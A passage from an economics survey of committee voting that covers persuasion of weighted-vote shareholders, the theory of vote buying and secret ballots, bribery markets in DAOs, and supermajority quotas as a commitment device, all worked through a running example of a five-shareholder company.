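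Kerman and Tenev therefore ask what the executive can achieve if sincere voting must also be an equilibrium. The executive then writes to slightly larger coalitions, in which the acquisition would still pass if any one member changed its vote. Under rule A, only the full committee is large enough, because if one small shareholder is missing, the others can't win without the large shareholder, whose vote is then decisive. The executive therefore has to send everyone the same message, and the chance of approval falls from 11/12 to 2/3.

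The executive does better if the large shareholder sells one of its three votes to a newcomer, which changes the rule to [4; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. With sincere shareholders, the chance of approval is still 11/12. But now no member is decisive when the coalition consists of the large shareholder and any four small ones, or of all five small ones without the large one.

On bad acquisitions, the executive can send a yes to the first kind with probability 1/2 in total, the large shareholder's limit. Each small shareholder is in four of these five coalitions and so has used up 2/5. This leaves 1/10 for the coalition of all five small ones. Bad acquisitions pass with probability 6/10, and the overall chance of approval is

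1/3 + 2/3 × 6/10 = 11/15

Private letters still help, but much less than with sincere shareholders.

Bardhi and Guo reach a different conclusion about strategic voters. They study committees in which each member has one vote, and prove that under any rule short of unanimity, a sender who can coordinate the messages can get approval almost every time. The sender does this by controlling what members infer from their own vote being decisive.

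Their method also works for rule A. Suppose the executive sends everyone a yes 99% of the time, whatever the evaluation found. In the other 1% of cases:

- If the acquisition is good, only one minimal winning coalition, chosen at random, receives a yes.
- If the acquisition is bad, either the large shareholder alone or three of the small ones receive a yes, which leaves the votes one short.

When everyone receives a yes, no vote is decisive. A shareholder who receives a yes is decisive only in the rare cases where the acquisition is good, so it should vote yes. One who receives a no is decisive only when the acquisition is bad, so it should vote no. Every shareholder therefore does strictly better by following its letter. The company approves 99.3% of acquisitions, even though a shareholder who receives a yes thinks the acquisition has only about a one-in-three chance of being good.

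Kerman and Tenev rule out such schemes by requiring each shareholder to vote for whichever option is more likely to be right, given their own letter. Strategic reasoning protects the company only when this requirement holds.

The scheme is also fragile. A shareholder who thinks the acquisition is probably bad votes for it because of an event that happens less than 1% of the time. Even a small personal harm from voting yes, such as angering a client, could outweigh that reason. *Pivotal persuasion* (Chan, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studies majority votes in which supporting the proposal harms members personally. It finds that members who are harmed less are more likely to support the proposal when it is wrong. It also shows that the sender can't be certain of success if, as in the example, no member deciding alone would support the proposal without persuasion.

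Most participants in Esponda and Vespa's experiment failed to work out what they could infer if their vote were decisive, even in a simple case. Real shareholders seem more likely to follow a letter that persuades them than to work out when their vote would matter. The figures that assume sincere voting are therefore the better guess for committees whose members don't talk to one another.

### The case for a demanding decision-maker

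So far, every shareholder has needed to be 50% sure. If they need different degrees of certainty, the voting rule determines whom the executive must convince. Suppose one shareholder wants to be 80% sure and the company requires unanimity. To convince that shareholder, a public report can be favourable on only an eighth of bad acquisitions instead of half. Good acquisitions still always pass. The less demanding shareholders also benefit from the better decisions.

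Alonso and Câmara prove a general version of this for public reports. If all members agree on how to rank proposals, and would agree on which to approve if they knew the facts, every member weakly prefers unanimity to any other quota. Bardhi and Guo similarly find that when all members' interests coincide, a sender who needs unanimity does exactly as well as if the most demanding member decided alone. Under unanimity, it also makes no difference whether the messages are public or private, or whether the sender approaches members one after another.

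When committee members have no evidence of their own, a demanding voting rule such as unanimity draws more information from the outsider. The conclusion about unanimity is the opposite when jurors have their own evidence, because a demanding rule then leads them to ignore it.

They might instead promise to reject any proposal that comes without complete information. Alonso and Câmara explain that this promise isn't credible because, if the executive publishes a very informative but incomplete report, a majority may still want to approve the acquisition, and nothing stops them from doing so. A quota is easier to write into a contract than a standard for how informative a report must be.

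Most committees can learn from an interested outsider and from their members' own research. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (Akkar, 2025) models both. A lobbyist first chooses any test it likes and publishes the result. Members can then pay to learn more in private before they vote. Akkar compares every possible voting rule, including ones far more complicated than weighted majority, and proves that the best rule lets the most demanding member decide alone. No other rule passes more good proposals, blocks more bad ones or leads members to spend less on research.

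To see why, suppose that the dictator in rule C would approve an acquisition with a 50% chance of being good if it couldn't learn any more, but would pay for an investigation whenever it thought the chance was between 20% and 80%. A report that left the chance at 50% would trigger an investigation, which might turn out badly for the executive. The executive does better with reports that either raise the chance to 80% or reveal that the acquisition is bad. Only an eighth of bad acquisitions then pass, instead of half. The dictator never has to investigate, because the executive avoids reports that would lead it to do so.

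No other rule can improve on making the most demanding member dictator. Evidence strong enough to satisfy that member would satisfy every other member too, so under any rule the committee would approve the proposal without investigating. The lobbyist can therefore get at least as many approvals under any other rule as from the dictator. Since the dictator already passes every good proposal, any further approvals must be of bad ones.

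The most demanding member is the one who needs the strongest evidence before they stop investigating. This may be a member who finds research easy rather than the one who most dislikes the proposal.

The argument depends heavily on the lobbyist's ability to run any test at no cost. Akkar gives a counterexample with only two tests. Two members think a proposal is as likely to be good as bad. To approve it, the first must be 80% sure it is good, and the second 60% sure. If the first member decides alone, the lobbyist chooses a test that gets 80% of good proposals approved and 80% of bad ones rejected. If the second decides alone, the lobbyist chooses the other test, which gets all good proposals approved but only a third of bad ones rejected. The first member rejects more bad proposals and the second approves more good ones, so neither is a better sole decision-maker in every respect.

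Akkar also assumes that members settle on the equilibrium the lobbyist likes best. In other equilibria, members might investigate after a convincing report because they expect their colleagues to do so. The committee might then do better than the theorem suggests, though its members would do more research.

The result also seems to conflict with the competence view, under which a company with one good judge and four fair ones did better under rule A than when the best judge decided alone. That view relies on the members' own knowledge, whereas Akkar's lobbyist can find out everything, so the members' judgments add little and the main task is to get the lobbyist to reveal information. If the outsider knows little more than the members, there is again good reason to pool the members' judgments.

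### Will the executive keep to the method?

All these results require the sender to stick to a method chosen in advance. Bardhi and Guo give two situations in which this is plausible. A research department may have to design its tests before it knows how good its invention is, and an industry body may follow a published rule book for all the projects it presents to regulators.

Private letters require a second kind of commitment. If the evaluation finds that an acquisition is bad, the executive must send a no to some shareholders, although it would rather send everyone a yes. Shareholders can check a public report against the method, but they could check the letters only by comparing them with each other, which would reveal the truth about the acquisition.

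If the executive wants every acquisition approved and can freely misreport the findings, the shareholders can't trust any message and will reject every acquisition. Li and Xu (2024), in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, study a case in which the person who runs the test can lie about the result but would also lose from some projects. They prove that the best test then has only two results, one that leads to a proposal and one that doesn't. If several results led to a proposal, the tester would always report the most persuasive one.

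Knowing less can make the tester more convincing. Suppose a third of acquisitions are good, half are poor and a sixth are disastrous. The executive gains 1 from a good or poor acquisition and loses 2 from a disastrous one. A single shareholder decides, and loses as much from a poor acquisition as it gains from a good one.

If the executive learned exactly which kind each acquisition was, it would propose all the good and poor ones. Only 40% of these are good, so the shareholder would refuse. If the executive instead uses a test that passes all the good acquisitions and two-thirds of the poor ones, half of those that pass are good, so the shareholder accepts. Those that fail are half poor and half disastrous, so the executive would lose by proposing one and has no reason to lie. The company therefore approves two-thirds of all acquisitions instead of none.

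Li and Xu find that when a project needs the consent of several people, only the one least likely to accept matters. The most demanding member is therefore still the one who matters when the sender can lie, at least under unanimity. The scheme for rule A fails if the executive can lie, because it relies on the executive sending a no, which the executive would never want to do.

### What if the shareholders compare letters?

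In the scheme for rule A, the five shareholders all receive a yes only if the acquisition is good, so if they compared letters, they would approve every good acquisition and no bad ones. The executive's chance of approval would then be 1/3, half of what it would be with an ordinary public report.

The executive can adjust if it knows who talks to whom. Kerman and Tenev point out that members who share all their information act as a single member with their combined votes. If two of the small shareholders in rule A compare letters, the company is in effect under rule B, and the chance of approval falls from 11/12 to 8/9. If the large shareholder compares letters with one small shareholder, they have four votes between them, so the company is in effect under rule C and private letters no longer help.

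The shareholders have good reason to talk to each other, since they all want to approve good acquisitions and reject bad ones. Bardhi and Guo note that members who would agree once they had pooled their information can share it truthfully in equilibrium. But there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores what the others say. Bardhi and Guo regard their results as a benchmark for the case where the members settle on the equilibrium the sender prefers.

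Members can probably compare letters most easily in a company with five shareholders, and much less easily in one with thousands. But the calculations are also harder in a large company. Kerman and Tenev note that listing all the minimal winning coalitions of a weighted rule is NP-hard. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019), in another paper called *Persuading Voters*, consider voters who have equal votes but want different things. They found an efficient way to compute the best private messages when a candidate needs a fixed number of votes, but proved that the best public message is hard even to approximate.

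### When members want different things

A public report can be harmful. Alonso and Câmara describe a proposal put to three voters, with three equally likely situations. In each situation, a different voter gains 1.1 and the other two lose 1 each. The proposal needs two votes to pass. With no information, each voter expects to lose 0.3 and votes no. With full information, two voters know they will lose, so the proposal fails again.

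A politician can nevertheless get the proposal approved every time by publishing a report that names one of the two losers. The other two voters then each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so both vote yes. Before seeing the report, each voter expects to lose 0.3, so all three would do better on average if nobody published it. If the proposal needed all three votes, it would never pass.

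In this example, the politician exploits real disagreement. But Alonso and Câmara show that, under simple majority, a public report can leave a majority of voters worse off than no report, even if all the voters would agree once they knew the facts. They only need to react differently to partial information.

Bardhi and Guo suggest another defence, limiting what each message can depend on. If each regulator cares about a different aspect of a project and can receive evidence only about that aspect, no sender can guarantee approval, even if the project doesn't need every regulator's consent. All the regulators also do better than when the evidence can depend on every aspect.

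If the project needs every regulator's consent, the sender may do best by telling the most demanding regulators the whole truth about the aspects of the project that concern them. The more lenient regulators then approve because they trust that the strict ones would have refused a bad project.

### How to test the theory

An experiment with rule A could test the competing predictions. Participants would play the five shareholders, and a computer would play the executive, so that nobody could doubt that the executive would follow the method. If the computer used the scheme for sincere shareholders, the experimenters could count how often participants vote yes after receiving a yes message. If nearly all do, about 92% of acquisitions will pass. If participants instead consider what it would mean if their vote were decisive, far fewer acquisitions will pass.

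A second group could vote under the scheme with 99% yes letters. This would test whether anyone votes for an acquisition they think is probably bad, on the reasoning that their vote would matter only if it were good. A third group could use a chat room before voting. If members compare letters there, the advantage of private messages should disappear.

The veto-player theorem offers the clearest test outside the laboratory. The IMF and the Security Council each take some decisions that one member can block and others that no single member can, so researchers could compare the two kinds within the same committee. If the theorem holds, outsiders should put more effort into sending members separate, differing messages when nobody has a veto. Checking this would require records of what each member heard before the vote, and lobbyists and chief executives have little reason to keep them.

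## Can an outsider with money buy the decision?

An outsider who can't persuade the members may be able to pay them. Suppose a supplier wants the company to buy an unsuitable machine. The purchase would cost the shareholders $10,000 per share, or $70,000 in total, so all of them oppose it. The supplier offers some of them money to vote yes. Any one vote might decide the outcome, so a shareholder who votes yes can be sure of not losing money only if the payment covers its whole loss from the purchase.

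The supplier needs four of the seven votes, so it must pay at least $40,000 in bribes under all four of the company's rules. Under rule A, it can pay the large shareholder and one small one, or all four small ones. Under rule C, it has to pay the dictator. If the machine earns the supplier between $40,000 and $70,000, the bribes are worth paying even though the shareholders lose more than the supplier gains. The holders of the other three shares together lose $30,000 and receive nothing.

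*On Legislative Lobbying under Political Uncertainty* (Tyutin and Zaporozhets, 2017) studies this simple case for weighted votes in general. When members' prices aren't proportional to their votes, finding the cheapest winning coalition is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. In a small committee, a buyer can compare all the coalitions.

### How weights set each member's price

In the company's case, a shareholder's price depends only on its own loss. But some members can charge more than their minimum because replacing them would be expensive for a buyer. *Lobbying and Campaigning with Applications to the Measure of Power* (Young, 1977) gives the example of New York City's Board of Estimate. In 1975 the mayor, controller and council president had four votes each, and the five borough presidents had two each. Twelve of the 22 votes were enough to win.

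Suppose that no member will take less than $1,000, perhaps because of the risk of getting caught. The three citywide officials are then the cheapest winning coalition, at $3,000. Each can raise their price to $2,000, but if one charged more, a lobbyist would save money by bribing two borough presidents instead. At these prices, every minimal winning coalition costs $6,000, and no group of members can all gain by changing their prices.

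With the same $1,000 minimum, the large shareholder in rule A could charge $3,000, because the buyer would otherwise have to pay three small shareholders $1,000 each. A decision would then cost $4,000. In rule B the largest shareholder could charge $2,000 and everyone else $1,000, so a decision would cost $3,000. In rule D each two-vote holder would get only $1,000, because the buyer could buy the other two instead. These prices are proportional to minimum integer weights, as they often are when members bargain among themselves.

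Young (1978), in *The allocation of funds in lobbying and campaigning*, finds that equilibrium prices exist if no member has a veto. The dictator in rule C has no competitor, so only the buyer's budget limits what it can charge. Even without a veto player, there may be more than one set of equilibrium prices. Young's 1977 report gives two equilibria for a committee with a quota of 11, weights of 5, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and a minimum price of $1. Prices are proportional to weights in one, while in the other the largest member charges $3 and everyone else charges $1.

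### Why a buyer with a rival pays more members

A buyer who expects opposition may do better to pay more members than it needs, because a large coalition makes it more expensive for a second buyer to win members back. Tim Groseclose and James Snyder explained this in 1996, and *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) summarises this line of work.

Suppose a competitor will spend up to $30,000 to stop the company from buying the machine, and makes its offers after the supplier does. The shareholders care only about the payments and take the better offer. If the supplier pays just the large shareholder and one small one under rule A, the competitor can stop the purchase by outbidding the supplier for either one, so the supplier has to pay each of them $30,000, or $60,000 in total. If the supplier instead pays the large shareholder $22,500 and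 each small one $7,500, the competitor would still have to spend $30,000 to win enough votes to stop the purchase, but the supplier spends $52,500.

The same calculation gives $50,000 for rule B, $45,000 for rule D and $30,000 for rule C. The amounts are 7/4 of the competitor's budget for A, 5/3 for B, 3/2 for D and 1 for C. In the persuasion problem, private letters and a public report differ by the same multiples when shareholders vote sincerely. Dispersed votes help an outsider with private information but make it more expensive for a buyer to hold off a rival.

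Young's 1978 article also covers opposing lobbyists with unequal resources. In that case, the equilibrium payments are essentially the nucleolus, which divides a sum so as to minimize the largest gap between what any coalition could get on its own and what it receives. Under rule A, the nucleolus is proportional to votes, and so are the supplier's payments of $22,500 and $7,500.

### Offers that pay well only for a decisive vote

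An unopposed buyer may need to pay almost nothing. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2000) imagines three neighbours who jointly own a green space. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and build on it, and two of the three must agree. Suppose each neighbour would lose $10,000 from the sale. The developer promises each of them $11,000 for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive, and $100 for any other yes vote.

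| Other neighbours who vote yes | Outcome for a neighbour who votes no | Outcome for a neighbour who votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $100 gain |
| One | $0 | $1,000 gain |
| Both | $10,000 loss | $9,900 loss |

Voting yes is better in every row, so all three neighbours vote yes. Nobody's vote is then decisive, and the developer gets the land for bribes of $300 while the neighbours lose $30,000. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each neighbour does best by voting yes, but all three would be better off if they all voted no.

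Dal Bó's basic version leaves out the $100. Voting yes is then never worse than voting no, but the neighbours could still all vote no in equilibrium. Adding the $100 rules out that equilibrium.

A single owner would never accept so little, because their vote is always decisive. Dal Bó applies this to regulators who would lose their salaries if they approved a bad project. A regulator deciding alone would demand a bribe worth at least the salary, but if a committee decides, threatening every member with the same loss does not raise the price. The argument holds for committees of any size and any majority requirement short of unanimity, and the developer needs to make offers to only one more member than the majority requires.

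Dal Bó gives each member one vote, but the argument also applies to weighted votes. Under rule A, if everyone plans to vote yes, the proposal still has four votes if the large shareholder switches to no, and six if a small one does. Nobody is decisive, so the supplier pays almost nothing. The same is true under rules B and D. Under rule C, the dictator is always decisive, so the supplier must pay it $40,000. The table also shows what happens if the company raises its quota from four to five.

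| Rule | Paying for votes, quota 4 | Paying well only for decisive votes, quota 4 | Paying for votes, quota 5 | Paying well only for decisive votes, quota 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) | $40,000 | Almost nothing | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| B (3, 2, 1, 1) | $40,000 | Almost nothing | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| C (4, 1, 1, 1) | $40,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| D (2, 2, 2, 1) | $40,000 | Almost nothing | $50,000 | Almost nothing |

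With decisive-vote offers, the buyer compensates only veto players for their losses. A veto has much the same effect here as it does against private letters, but a veto player who accepts compensation doesn't protect anyone else. Under rule C, the dictator breaks even and the other shareholders lose $30,000.

### Does the buyer have to be believed?

The scheme depends on large promises that the buyer expects never to keep, so it may fail if members doubt them. Dal Bó therefore considers the case where members ignore any set of offers that could cost the buyer more than it gains from the decision.

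The developer can get around this obstacle if it gains more than $20,000 from the sale. It can then credibly promise two of the neighbours full compensation if their yes votes prove decisive, and offer the third a small sum for voting yes. The first two will vote yes whatever happens. The third sees that the sale will go through anyway and takes the small sum. Nobody's vote is then decisive, so a buyer who could afford to compensate a majority avoids having to do so. By the same reasoning, the company's supplier needs to gain more than $40,000.

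The developer benefits from being known to be rich or to have a lot at stake, whereas most buyers try to hide how much they want something. The third neighbour must also know what the developer offered the other two, which is a problem if the offers are illegal.

Uncertainty about members' losses makes the decision harder to buy, as Tyutin and Zaporozhets also find. A buyer who doesn't know how much each member would lose has to promise enough to satisfy the most reluctant one. Dal Bó shows that the buyer can still get the decision for free if losses have a known upper limit and members believe any promise, but may have to pay if members believe only modest promises.

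### Secret ballots

A buyer who sees only the result can't tell whose vote was decisive. The buyer can still promise money if the proposal passes, but Dal Bó proves that this requires fully compensating a winning coalition. In the company's case, that would cost the supplier slightly more than $40,000. Secrecy therefore stops the supplier from getting the decision for almost nothing, but the supplier can still buy it. Secrecy doesn't help against a buyer who would have paid openly for four votes, since that costs about the same.

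Secrecy also makes it harder to hold members to account. Suppose the three neighbours are instead elected representatives, each of whom loses $10,000 if a bad project passes and values staying in office at $5,000. If votes are public, constituents remove only those who voted for the project. The buyer can then offer each member $5,000 and promise more if that member's vote is decisive. When all three vote for the project, no single vote is decisive, so the buyer spends only $15,000. If votes are secret, constituents replace everyone when a bad project passes, and the buyer has to pay two members $15,000 each, for a total of $30,000.

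If staying in office is worth $30,000 to each member, the price is $80,000 whether the ballot is secret or public. Public votes are then preferable, because constituents can remove the members who sold their votes and keep the honest ones. Dal Bó uses this to explain why general elections have secret ballots while legislatures usually vote in public. The argument assumes that constituents can recognise a bad project.

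### Agreements among members

The neighbours can't protect themselves just by promising one another to vote no, because once the developer adds the small payment for votes that aren't decisive, each neighbour does better by breaking the promise. A binding agreement that makes anyone who votes yes pay those who vote no can raise the price of the decision to the developer's entire gain. The members need enough money to make these payments and some way to enforce them, which Dal Bó suggests a disciplined political party could provide.

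Young describes a similar cartel on the Board of Estimate. The five borough presidents together are two votes short of a majority, so every winning coalition includes at least one of the three citywide officials. If all three demanded a very high price, a lobbyist would have to pay it to at least one of them. Young thinks such an agreement would be fragile, since some officials might receive nothing unless all three shared the proceeds.

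A committee can also let its members hear the offers and then vote in secret on whether to switch to unanimity. Dal Bó shows that this always stops an outsider from buying the decision for almost nothing. In the neighbours' case, the developer must pay about $10,000 if a switch needs all three votes, $20,000 if it needs two and $30,000 if any one neighbour can demand it. In the last case, each neighbour in effect has a veto, which could also block good proposals when members disagree.

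Louis-Sidois and Musolff consider a milder kind of cooperation, in which members always settle on the equilibrium they like best. The buyer can pay members only for their own yes votes, regardless of how others vote. In their example, a committee of three needs two votes to pass a proposal. Each member privately knows its own loss, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to, say, $10,000.

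If the buyer pays just two members, it must offer each of them $10,000 to be certain of success. Paying all three is cheaper because each is less likely to be decisive. Suppose everyone votes yes if their loss is below a fraction v of $10,000. A member is then decisive with probability 2v(1 − v), and a member exactly at the cutoff is indifferent if the bribe is

$10,000 × v × 2v(1 − v)

This peaks at $2,963, when v is 2/3. With any larger bribe, everyone votes yes in every equilibrium. The buyer therefore spends about $8,900 on three members instead of $20,000 on two. In general, when all bribes are equal and members who receive the same offer follow the same strategy, the cheapest plan is to bribe at least about 1.5 times as many members as the number of yes votes needed, or the whole committee if it is smaller than that. If members' losses vary widely enough, paying everyone is cheapest,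 however large the committee.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) find that this works only if the buyer makes its offers in public. If the offers are private, members suspect that the buyer has approached only as many of them as it needs, and each demands the full $10,000.

They see a resemblance to the methods of Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader, who tampered with the jury in a 1962 trial. According to a former associate's testimony, Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as possible, offered little compared with what was at stake, and made surprisingly little effort to hide it. For one juror, a promise of help with a promotion was enough. The story fits the theory, but a single case can't show that jurors accepted small rewards because they thought their votes wouldn't matter.

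### Are larger committees harder to buy?

More members might seem to mean more people to bribe, but each of them is also less likely to be decisive. In the 2019 version, if members vote one after another and m of the n votes pass a proposal, the buyer must offer every member

$10,000 / (n − m + 1)

A committee of three that decides by simple majority then costs $15,000 to buy, and one of 101 costs only about $19,800. If all 101 members had to agree, the price would be $1.01 million. Adding members without increasing the number of votes needed makes the committee cheaper to buy.

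Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016), in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, reach the opposite conclusion about size, but for committees that must be unanimous and vote in secret. Each additional member is then another person to bribe, and may be harder to corrupt than the rest. They find that it can be worth appointing experts who add no information, to make bribery unprofitable. Keeping members' names secret, as academic journals do with reviewers, also helps because a briber may waste money on people who aren't on the committee.

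The two conclusions are compatible. Extra members protect a committee from outside buyers if each member has a veto, but they may make it easier to buy under majority rule. In a company, splitting a large holding among many small shareholders would not by itself make decisions harder to buy.

### Votes for sale in token-weighted organisations

Vote buying is already a business in some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are blockchain projects that usually weight votes by token holdings. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the combined value of DAO treasuries at more than $22 billion in August 2024 and notes that a few large holders often determine the result. Low turnout adds to their influence. If only half of all tokens are voted and the smaller voters favour a proposal by two to one, large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can defeat it.

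*B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025) reports a vote-buying market worth over $250 million in Curve, one such project. In Arbitrum, another, a service called LobbyFi controls between 8% and 14% of the votes on major proposals. In Dal Bó's simplest case, a buyer gets votes for almost nothing. The size of the Curve market suggests that buyers there pay more than that, perhaps partly because they compete with each other.

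DAOs don't yet have lasting ballot secrecy, although some are moving towards it. Unequal votes make secrecy harder to achieve. If the company under rule A announces a result of five votes to two, everybody knows the large shareholder, who has more than two votes, was on the winning side. If seven shareholders had one vote each, the same announcement wouldn't reveal how anyone voted.

Breckenridge and colleagues tested how much exact vote totals would reveal if DAOs kept ballots secret. They used 3,844 past proposals from 31 organisations, where they could check their deductions against the public record. The totals revealed at least one voter's choice with certainty in 81.0% of proposals and every voter's choice in 29.2%. In proposals where any choices were revealed, the totals exposed an average of 41.6% of the ballots, which carried 85.1% of the voting weight.

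A buyer who can see how a member voted needs to pay only the member's loss multiplied by the chance that its vote is decisive. A buyer who sees only the result has to pay the full loss. If the other shareholders in rule A vote as if by coin toss, the large shareholder is decisive 7/8 of the time and each small one 1/8 of the time. Keeping individual votes secret then raises a small shareholder's price from $1,250 to $10,000, but the large shareholder's only from $26,250 to $30,000.

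Breckenridge and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated bribery on 3,582 proposals from 30 organisations. They estimated how much a buyer would have to spend for a 90% chance of reversing each result. They compared full disclosure of every ballot with publishing only the winner, and with publishing the correct winner alongside totals that include random noise. The noise was at most 10% of the total voting weight 95% of the time. The table shows how many times more expensive each alternative made bribery, as a geometric average.

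| Proposals | Totals with noise | Winner only |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,582 | 1.5 times | 2.9 times |
| The 649 in which at least five voters would have to change sides to reverse the result | 4.1 times | 14.2 times |

Noise had little effect in most organisations because a few large holders could decide the outcome. In Balancer, one holder had a majority of the votes on almost every two-option proposal, so announcing the winner revealed how that holder voted, as with the dictator in rule C. Even when all ballots were public, the cheapest plan the researchers found for an ApeCoin proposal with 452 voters paid only 29 of them, all large holders.

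These figures depend on guesses about what voters wanted. The simulation assumes that each voter had about an 84% chance of preferring the option they chose, and it leaves out people who abstained. The researchers report that changing the amount of uncertainty affects the estimated cost of bribery but has little effect on the comparison between methods of publication. The multiples are therefore more reliable than the estimated cost of any particular decision.

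Spreading tokens more widely would make secrecy more effective, but Fábrega and colleagues prove that, in their model, the danger of systemic bribery rises as an organisation becomes more decentralised. Small holders are rarely decisive, so a buyer who can see their ballots can win them over cheaply. An organisation that breaks up its large holdings therefore needs secret ballots more than it did before.

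## Can the committee bind itself, and will its weights last?

A committee that resists outsiders may still go back on its own decisions. Suppose the company promises its engineers a bonus if they finish a new product early. Once they have finished, the shareholders could cancel the bonus and would gain by doing so. The engineers can foresee this, so the promise isn't credible and they don't make the extra effort.

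Economists call this problem dynamic inconsistency, and usually trace it to a 1977 paper by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. A central bank faces it when it promises low inflation. Once firms and workers have agreed wages on that basis, a little extra inflation would raise employment. A completely rigid rule would remove the temptation, but the bank then couldn't react to a recession. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff suggested appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Such a banker would still respond to shocks, but less strongly.

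### A high quota as a promise

A committee can do the same job if changing its policy takes a supermajority, according to *Committees with supermajority voting yield commitment with flexibility* (Dal Bó, 2006). Members observe a shock and then vote on what to do. The higher the quota, the larger the shock must be before enough of them vote for change. Dal Bó proves that, under certain conditions on preferences, some quota makes a large, randomly chosen committee act exactly like the conservative policymaker the median citizen would want.

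The committee has an advantage over the banker because it can use simple majority on questions where there is no promise to keep, while the banker would be just as conservative on those. Dal Bó finds that members who choose the quota by simple majority beforehand will pick the median member's preferred supermajority where commitment is a problem and simple majority where it isn't. An earlier version of the paper, *Supermajority voting rules* (2002), extends the argument to capital taxes and patents, which governments may want to change once firms have invested.

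Suppose the company's five shareholders would vote to cancel the bonus if sales fell by at least 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% respectively. Before the engineers start, all five agree that the best promise is to cancel only if sales fall by 40% or more. With one vote each, they can make this promise credible by requiring four votes to cancel. Under a simple majority rule, they would cancel if sales fell by 30%.

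Under rule A, where one shareholder has three votes and four have one each, the right quota depends on who holds the large block. The table shows how far sales must fall before the company cancels.

| Fall at which the large shareholder would cancel | Quota 4 | Quota 5 | Quota 6 | Quota 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
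| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With a quota of six, the company keeps its promise unless the large shareholder is the most reluctant of the five. With a quota of five, it might cancel at 30%, 40% or 50%. In Dal Bó's large committee, the mix of opinions is predictable, so a designer can set the quota without knowing who will serve. With a large block, the result depends on one shareholder's views, which the engineers may not know.

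Dal Bó also finds that the best quota is higher when the temptation to break the promise is stronger, when members are more alike and when the economy is less volatile. If the company's shareholders were more alike and would cancel at 28%, 29%, 30%, 31% and 32%, requiring four votes out of five instead of three would raise the cancellation point by only one percentage point. In a calm economy, the committee loses less by being slow to react.

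Some evidence suggests that committees stick to the status quo more than individuals do. A 2010 law moved interest-rate decisions at the Bank of Israel from the governor alone to a committee. Ruge-Murcia and Riboni (2015) compared decisions before and after the change and found a larger bias towards the status quo under the committee. The comparison covers only one bank and doesn't show whether the public trusted the committee's promises more.

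Legislatures could use a high quota to restrain their own borrowing. Arawatari and Ono (2026), in *Optimal Supermajority Threshold for Suspending Fiscal Rules*, model a governing party that borrows to fund its favourite spending because it may soon lose power. They find that suspending a spending rule should take more than a simple majority. But the government may have to bargain for the extra votes. According to *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits*, this bargaining can improve the result when the government's majority is small, but when the majority is large, the bargaining distorts spending and may leave voters worse off than they would be with no restriction.

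### Pledges to turn down low offers

Individual members can also try to bind themselves. Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a negotiator can gain by publicly committing to an aggressive position. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) adds such commitments to the Baron–Ferejohn bargaining game. Before each round, every member can pledge to reject any share below a chosen amount. Each pledge then holds with a fixed probability, and otherwise the member finds an excuse to drop it. A random draw picks the proposer, whose own pledge lapses.

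Suppose three partners must agree unanimously on how to divide $400,000. Each round of delay makes the money worth a fifth less to them, and pledges hold half the time. In one equilibrium, each partner pledges to reject any share below $200,000, and waiting for the next round is worth $100,000 to each of them.

- If neither of the other partners' pledges holds, the proposer pays them $100,000 each and keeps $200,000.
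- If one pledge holds, the proposer pays $200,000 to that partner and $100,000 to the other, and keeps $100,000.
- If both hold, they use up the whole $400,000, so the proposer prefers to wait.

A quarter of rounds therefore end without agreement. When someone else proposes, a pledge raises a partner's average payoff from $100,000 to $125,000, so no partner wants to be the only one without a pledge. But delay costs the partners a combined $25,000 on average.

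If any two of the three could pass a proposal, these pledges would be useless, because the proposer would leave out the partner who demanded more. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that under any quota short of unanimity, even one that lets a proposal pass with only one member against it, every equilibrium of the kind they study leads to immediate agreement. Under unanimity, an equilibrium with delay always exists, and one without delay exists only if pledges are likely enough to hold and the committee is small enough. The damage is greatest when the committee is large and meetings are far apart.

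This suggests that a quota just below unanimity can make a promise credible without encouraging hard bargaining. Under rule A, every shareholder has a veto at a quota of seven, but only the large shareholder has one at six, so a proposer can pass over any one small shareholder who demands too much. The large shareholder's pledge would still be effective, since nobody else can replace its votes.

Miettinen and Vanberg deliberately leave out the main argument for unanimity, that it protects members from decisions that harm them. Giving up unanimity can also be difficult. Under the European Union's draft constitution of 2003, the European Council could move a policy area from unanimity to qualified majority voting only by a unanimous decision.

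### When the rule can change itself

A high quota protects a promise only if the committee can't easily lower the quota. California used to require two-thirds of voters to approve school bonds, but a simple majority of voters could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% of voters approved cutting it to 55%.

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2000) calls a voting rule self-stable if no rival rule could win a vote held under the current one. It assumes that each member wants to get its way as often as possible on future proposals. Members don't yet know what those proposals will be, but they know how likely each member is to favour change. Every member has one vote in the model, so the rules differ only in their quota.

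If all members are equally likely to favour change, simple majority is the only self-stable quota in a committee with an odd number of members. This is true even if each member opposes 99 proposals out of 100, because when the committee splits, each member is more likely to be on the larger side than the smaller, and simple majority lets the larger side win.

When members differ, there may be no self-stable quota. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, three of five members favour half of all proposals, the fourth favours 3/8 of them and the fifth 3/16. The first three would like a quota of two, the fourth a quota of three and the fifth a quota of four. Under a quota of three, the first three members can lower it to two, but the other two then have enough votes to raise it again. Larger quotas don't last either, since at least four members would lower a quota of four and all five would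 lower a quota of five.

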